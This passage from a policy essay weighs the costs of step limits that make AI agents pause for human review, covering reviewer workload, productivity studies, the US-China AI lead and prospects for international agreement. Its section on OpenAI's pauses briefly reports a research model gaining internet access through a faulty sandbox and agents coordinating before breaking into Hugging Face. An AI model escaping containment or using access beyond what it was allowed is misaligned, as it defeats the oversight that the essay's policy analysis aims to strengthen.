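| 500 | 3 | 15 minutes | 3.0 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 50 | 39 | 3.25 hours | 6.0 hours | 25.5 hours |
| 10 | 199 | 16.6 hours | 19.4 hours | 119 hours |

A limit of 500 steps slows the job only slightly. If the limit is 10 steps, waiting for reviewers takes far longer than the work itself, and the company would have to assign someone to stay available while the agent runs.

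A firm with many agents can keep its reviewers busy by moving them from one agent to the next. At a limit of 500 steps, an agent works for 42 minutes and then needs five minutes of review, so one person can look after about nine agents. At a limit of 50 steps, the agent works for four minutes between reviews, and one person cannot keep up with two agents. A firm with 100 agents would need about 11 reviewers on duty under the looser limit and 55 under the stricter one.

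Five minutes is too little for 500 steps, though. The reviewer would have 0.6 seconds for each step, and the people who found hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a single small task. If a reviewer instead needs two minutes to work out what the agent has been doing, plus five seconds for each step, the database job takes 2.2 hours of human time at a limit of 500, 4.0 hours at 50 and 9.4 hours at 10. A high limit still takes less time, but much of its apparent advantage comes from assuming that the reviewer hardly looks.

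The size of these costs depends on what the limited agent is compared with. If an employee needs five minutes to move each of the 500 records by hand, the job takes nearly 42 hours. An agent with a limit of 10 steps would still save more than half of that time. The company would be at a disadvantage only against a rival whose agent did not have to stop for review.

Many firms could also tolerate the delay. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had agents that could work in the background. Some teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. Developers said an agent that took five minutes was still more than 10 times faster than giving the task to a colleague. But five of the 20 teams needed immediate responses, including two that built voice agents, whose callers would not wait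 for an employee to review the last 50 steps.

### Whether agents that stop less produce more

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, going back to manual approval would cut their output by a fifth. A limit of 50 steps should reduce output by less than that, because it would interrupt the agent far less often than approval prompts do.

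The true effect may be much smaller, because these customers chose whether to turn auto mode on. Suppose keen developers ship 10 pull requests a month and others ship eight, with or without auto mode. If only the keen ones turn it on, its users will ship 25% more than the others even though the mode has no effect.

There is good evidence that keen developers adopt such tools first. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive before they started. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but He and colleagues attributed a gain of only about 46% to AI after comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the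 same month.

Anthropic's figure could also be too low. It compares people who use auto mode with people who don't, and the second group includes some who have turned off permission checks altogether as well as those who approve actions manually.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

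### Whether people are already the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch, holds back the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that arrives at a stage and the human effort there, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Their formula for a single stage holds human effort fixed. If it can vary, the formula becomes

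Y = 1 / ∛(θ/A³ + (1 − θ)/H³)

Here A is the amount of incoming work, H is human effort and Y is output, each as a multiple of its level before AI. The weight θ measures how much output depends on the incoming work.

Suppose θ is one half and agents raise the incoming work to 2.8 times its old level, as with commits. Output then rises by 24%. Even an infinite supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

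Suppose a step limit slows the agents so that they produce a quarter less. A falls to 2.1, and output falls by about 2%. But if the reviews use up a tenth of the human effort available at this stage, H falls to 0.9 and output falls by almost 10%. The second loss is larger because people are the bottleneck, so time they spend on reviews reduces output more than time the agents spend waiting.

A limit would therefore burden firms less than it appears to only if the reviews it requires replace other human work, which is possible. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that a developer at Google spends about 60 minutes shepherding an average change through review. A five-minute checkpoint that caught a mistake early might save some of that hour. If the same people had to do both the checkpoints and the usual final review, the limit would make the bottleneck worse.

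It is also uncertain whether review holds releases back. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Some of the extra software may not have been worth releasing. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

At one company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although that is a crude measure of quality.

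Human review stopped being a bottleneck at this company only when the company began to skip it for some changes. A law requiring a person to review every change would have prevented that. At the later volume, people would have had to review 47% more pull requests than they did, when each reviewer's load had already doubled.

Other companies seem to have kept more of the delay from human review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91%. A step limit would probably slow such teams less than it would slow a firm that had stopped reviewing much of its code.

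### Who would lose most

A limit of 50 steps would hardly affect firms whose agents follow a short, fixed procedure and hand the result to an employee, as in insurance approvals or drafts for customer support staff. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed allowed their agents only to read data, so they would use almost no steps under a law that counted only outside changes. In the two-firm example, such a firm would gain close to nothing by ignoring the limit.

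Some firms that use agents for longer tasks already keep people in charge of the riskiest parts. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set up his agent so that auto mode cannot approve messages to other people. A rule about consequential actions would add little work for these firms in such cases, but a step limit would add reviews of their routine work.

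A limit would most hurt firms that run many agents at once, leave them unattended and measure success automatically. Their agents can keep improving a result overnight, and a human reviewer may do little to raise the score.

AI laboratories fit this description well. They can set agents to improve a model's test results, run many experiments in parallel and use each improvement in the next round. If these gains build on one another, a delay sets a laboratory back more than it does a company that moves a database once. The reviewers would also have to understand the research, and the time of people who do is scarce.

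Public code gives some idea of how much extra review a limit would require. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests from people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewing all of that group's pull requests would take more than three times as many reviews. The laboratories' private projects may differ.

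A laboratory's costs would also depend heavily on how the law counted steps. An agent that starts a training run and waits six hours for the result may take only a few steps. If the experiment stays inside a sandbox, a law that counted only steps that change something outside it might count none of them. That would spare laboratories most of the expense but leave much of the research that worries Amodei without any required review.

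## Whether rivals outside the rule would overtake

A country that limits its own AI labs falls behind only if the limit sets them back by more than their lead. Researchers fairly often measure how far behind the rivals are. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much a limit would slow the labs, although a recent investigation at Anthropic gives some idea.

### The size of the lead

The strongest rivals outside American law are Chinese, and many of their best models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the best public closed models, based on when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same benchmark score.

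This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. If nobody released a better open-weight model for six months, the lag would reach eight months without any lab changing its pace.

Most other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

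Open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months on long agent tasks, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, even without a limit on closed models. That forecast looks shaky, because Raschka's figures show no steady decline in the lag at release, which was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

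All these figures describe public models. Labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead could be larger or smaller. Some open-weight developers are American. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. A US law could limit the agents Amazon runs, though not necessarily those run by everyone who downloads its model.

### Chips and copying

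The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They worked out Horinger's power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimated which chips Huawei had installed. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

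Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites, but the 7% compares two data centers, not two countries. Nationally, the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), and about seven times as much according to Wang. Those ratios would give China 11–14% of the American total.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

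If the rule works, the lead should grow. Unnamed sources in a November report in *The Business Times* said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a lag of up to nine months. Huawei could not easily replace the foreign chips, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

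Looser chip export rules would help China catch up. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the gap because the follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's recent gains, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

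Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower needs a stronger model to copy. If a limit slowed American labs, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from and might slow down too. Theft is more dangerous. Parrack warns that a rival that stole a model's weights could eliminate much or all of the American lead overnight, however fast American labs had been working.

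### How long a lead would last

Suppose the rival keeps improving at the leader's old pace, and the leader loses a share d of its speed. If the rival starts L months behind, it catches up after L/d months.

| Speed the leader loses | Time to use up a lead of 3 months | Time to use up a lead of 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 15 months | 2.5 years |
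| 40% | 7.5 months | 15 months |

If human reviews stretched the time a lab needed to double its AI's capability from six months to seven and a half, the lab would lose 20% of its speed. A rival outside the rule that started three months behind would catch up after 15 months. That is soon enough to worry a government, but it also gives the government time to notice the lead shrinking and raise the limit.

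The formula is crude because it assumes that chip rules stay the same and that the rival can pass the leader as easily as follow it, which distillation makes doubtful. The main difficulty is finding d, which depends heavily on whose agents have to stop for review.

### Limits on deployed agents

A limit on agents that companies use for ordinary work, such as moving customer records, slows those companies down and raises their costs. It may also reduce AI developers' sales, if customers buy fewer agents or prefer foreign ones. It delays the next model only indirectly, by reducing the earnings that pay for part of the labs' research.

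A formula devised by Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to describe how labs improve their software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes research work by people and AI, and compute is what the lab uses for research and development. If a deployment limit cost a lab 10% of its sales, and the lab cut its research compute by 10%, its progress would slow by about 5%. At that rate, a three-month lead would last more than five years. Investors might cover the lost revenue, in which case the lead would not shrink.

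A country can also lose ground by using AI less, even if its models stay ahead. Parrack argues that having nine times as much compute as China could give the United States roughly nine times as many AI workers, in its economy and its armed forces, even if Chinese models were just as good. He wants to slow research inside the labs while the country keeps deploying AI.

A strict limit on deployed agents would undermine that plan, because running more agents would require more human reviewers. In the earlier example with five-minute reviews, a firm with 100 agents needed 55 reviewers on duty at a limit of 50 steps. With 900 agents it would need about 495. The country with more chips would gain little from them unless it also had many more people to do the reviews, or set a much higher limit. For this kind of national strength, the race objection is fairly strong against low limits, although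 it is about productivity and has little to do with who builds the best model first.

### Limits inside laboratories

Agents that help build the next model matter much more to the race. The best evidence of how much they contribute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

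METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Measured on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

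METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Banning agents from its research would therefore slow it by about 40%, and it would lose a three-month lead in seven and a half months.

METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. With the same 80% share, a figure of 1.3 means a ban would reduce Anthropic's speed by 18%, and a three-month lead would last about 16 months. With a figure of 3, the ban would reduce its speed by 53%, and the lead would last less than six months. The real loss could be larger, because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period.

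Tadepalli disputes the 80%. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas, and that this extra computing power accounts for some of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, research compute also covers experiments. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If it were half, a ban on agents would slow Anthropic by a quarter, and a three-month lead would last a year.

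A step limit is much milder than a ban. Suppose reviews reduced the total research work done by people and agents by a quarter. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, progress would slow by about 15%, and a three-month lead would last about 20 months. If reviews halved the research work, progress would slow by about 32%, and the lead would last a little over nine months. Both estimates assume the law counts steps agents take inside a sandbox, which it might not.

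Parrack is more optimistic about the race because of the American advantage in chips. He estimates that a leading US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. Even after losing 40% of its speed, the American lab would still be slightly faster. But if American labs have that much extra speed, their lead over Chinese models should be growing, and the public figures do not show this clearly. Chinese labs may be using distillation and published research to make up for much of their disadvantage in chips.

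A laboratory limit will probably slow a lab more over time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If AI raised Anthropic's pace to four times the old one, and the pace without AI stayed at 1.2 times, a ban on agents would cut its speed by 70%. Rivals are also getting better agents. A lab three months behind can soon use agents about as capable as the leader's current ones, although it may have fewer chips to run them on. So a limit that seems tolerable in 2026 could slow a lab much more in 2027, when the work it covers would also be more dangerous.

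Setting the right limit would require evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. A regulator also can't simply rely on the company's own assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

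### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has recently slowed down twice. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

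OpenAI remained competitive. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google had kept releasing models, and Neon was its fourth in seven weeks.

This is weak evidence that a lab can slow down safely. The second pause lasted 11 days, and much of the work behind OpenAI's November models may have been finished before it began. The ranking also doesn't show how much progress OpenAI lost, and it might have ranked first without the pause. Unlike a pause, a step limit continues, so a lab whose research slowed by 15% would lose about 55 days of progress every year.

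The pauses are better evidence for another of Parrack's arguments, that accidents slow labs down too. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although the first affected only part of the company's training. A limit that slowed research by 5% would delay a lab by 18 days a year, so it could save time overall if it prevented pauses like these in that year.

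Whether it would have prevented them is much less clear. A reviewer might have noticed agents coordinating on a message board before they broke into Hugging Face. But a model can get onto the internet through a faulty sandbox in its first few steps, and a better sandbox would be a more direct solution.

### Whether rivals would accept the same rule

If China adopted the same limit, the size of the American lead would matter much less. The time available to reach an agreement depends on how much the limit slows American developers. With a three-month lead and a 15% loss of speed, governments would have about 20 months before those developers lost their lead.

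The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for 2027, when Britain will chair the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026). An optimist would point out that the United States and China both belong to the G20, and that the timetable fits within those 20 months. Countries that agreed on human oversight in principle could later agree on which agents must stop for human review.

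But "human oversight" can mean almost anything, including having a person who could interrupt an agent but never does. G20 declarations do not bind their signatories, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. The compact therefore seems useful mainly as a first meeting, since it could produce a statement that everyone signs but that doesn't require any agents to stop.

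Talks on autonomous weapons are further along. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. *The Science Diplomat* reports that experts have two years to write the rules, and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

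Those dates support the sceptic's case almost on their own. If the length of the tasks open models can handle kept doubling every 3.9 months, it would grow about 70-fold by the time the experts had finished. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 2027.

Still, weapons are harder to limit than AI agents, because an army whose weapons wait for a human may lose a battle, whereas a company whose agents wait usually loses some money. If rival powers can agree even to start writing rules for weapons, they might agree sooner on agents that threaten all of them, especially after an accident. The two bills on AI agents in the U.S. House followed the Hugging Face break-in, so politicians can act quickly after an incident, although introducing a bill is much easier than concluding a treaty.

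No published Chinese rule seems to limit how many steps an agent may take, though China does regulate AI in other ways. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require security assessments and algorithm filings for public services that could influence public opinion. Beijing has shown it is willing to control its AI companies, and it has its own reasons to dislike unsupervised agents. But the measures exempt developers that do not offer their systems to the public in China. A Chinese step limit with the same exemption would cover customer-service agents but not the agents designing the next model, which are the ones American labs would worry about.

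Each government would also have to check that the other's labs were complying. Logs of an agent's steps stay inside the company, and neither country is likely to let the other read them. An agreement about computing power would be easier to verify, since Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of the Horinger data center from photographs of its roofs. However, their confidence interval is wide, and a photograph can't show whether chips are running experiments or serving customers. Tadepalli's analysis also supports limits on research compute, because he thinks such compute explains much of the acceleration.
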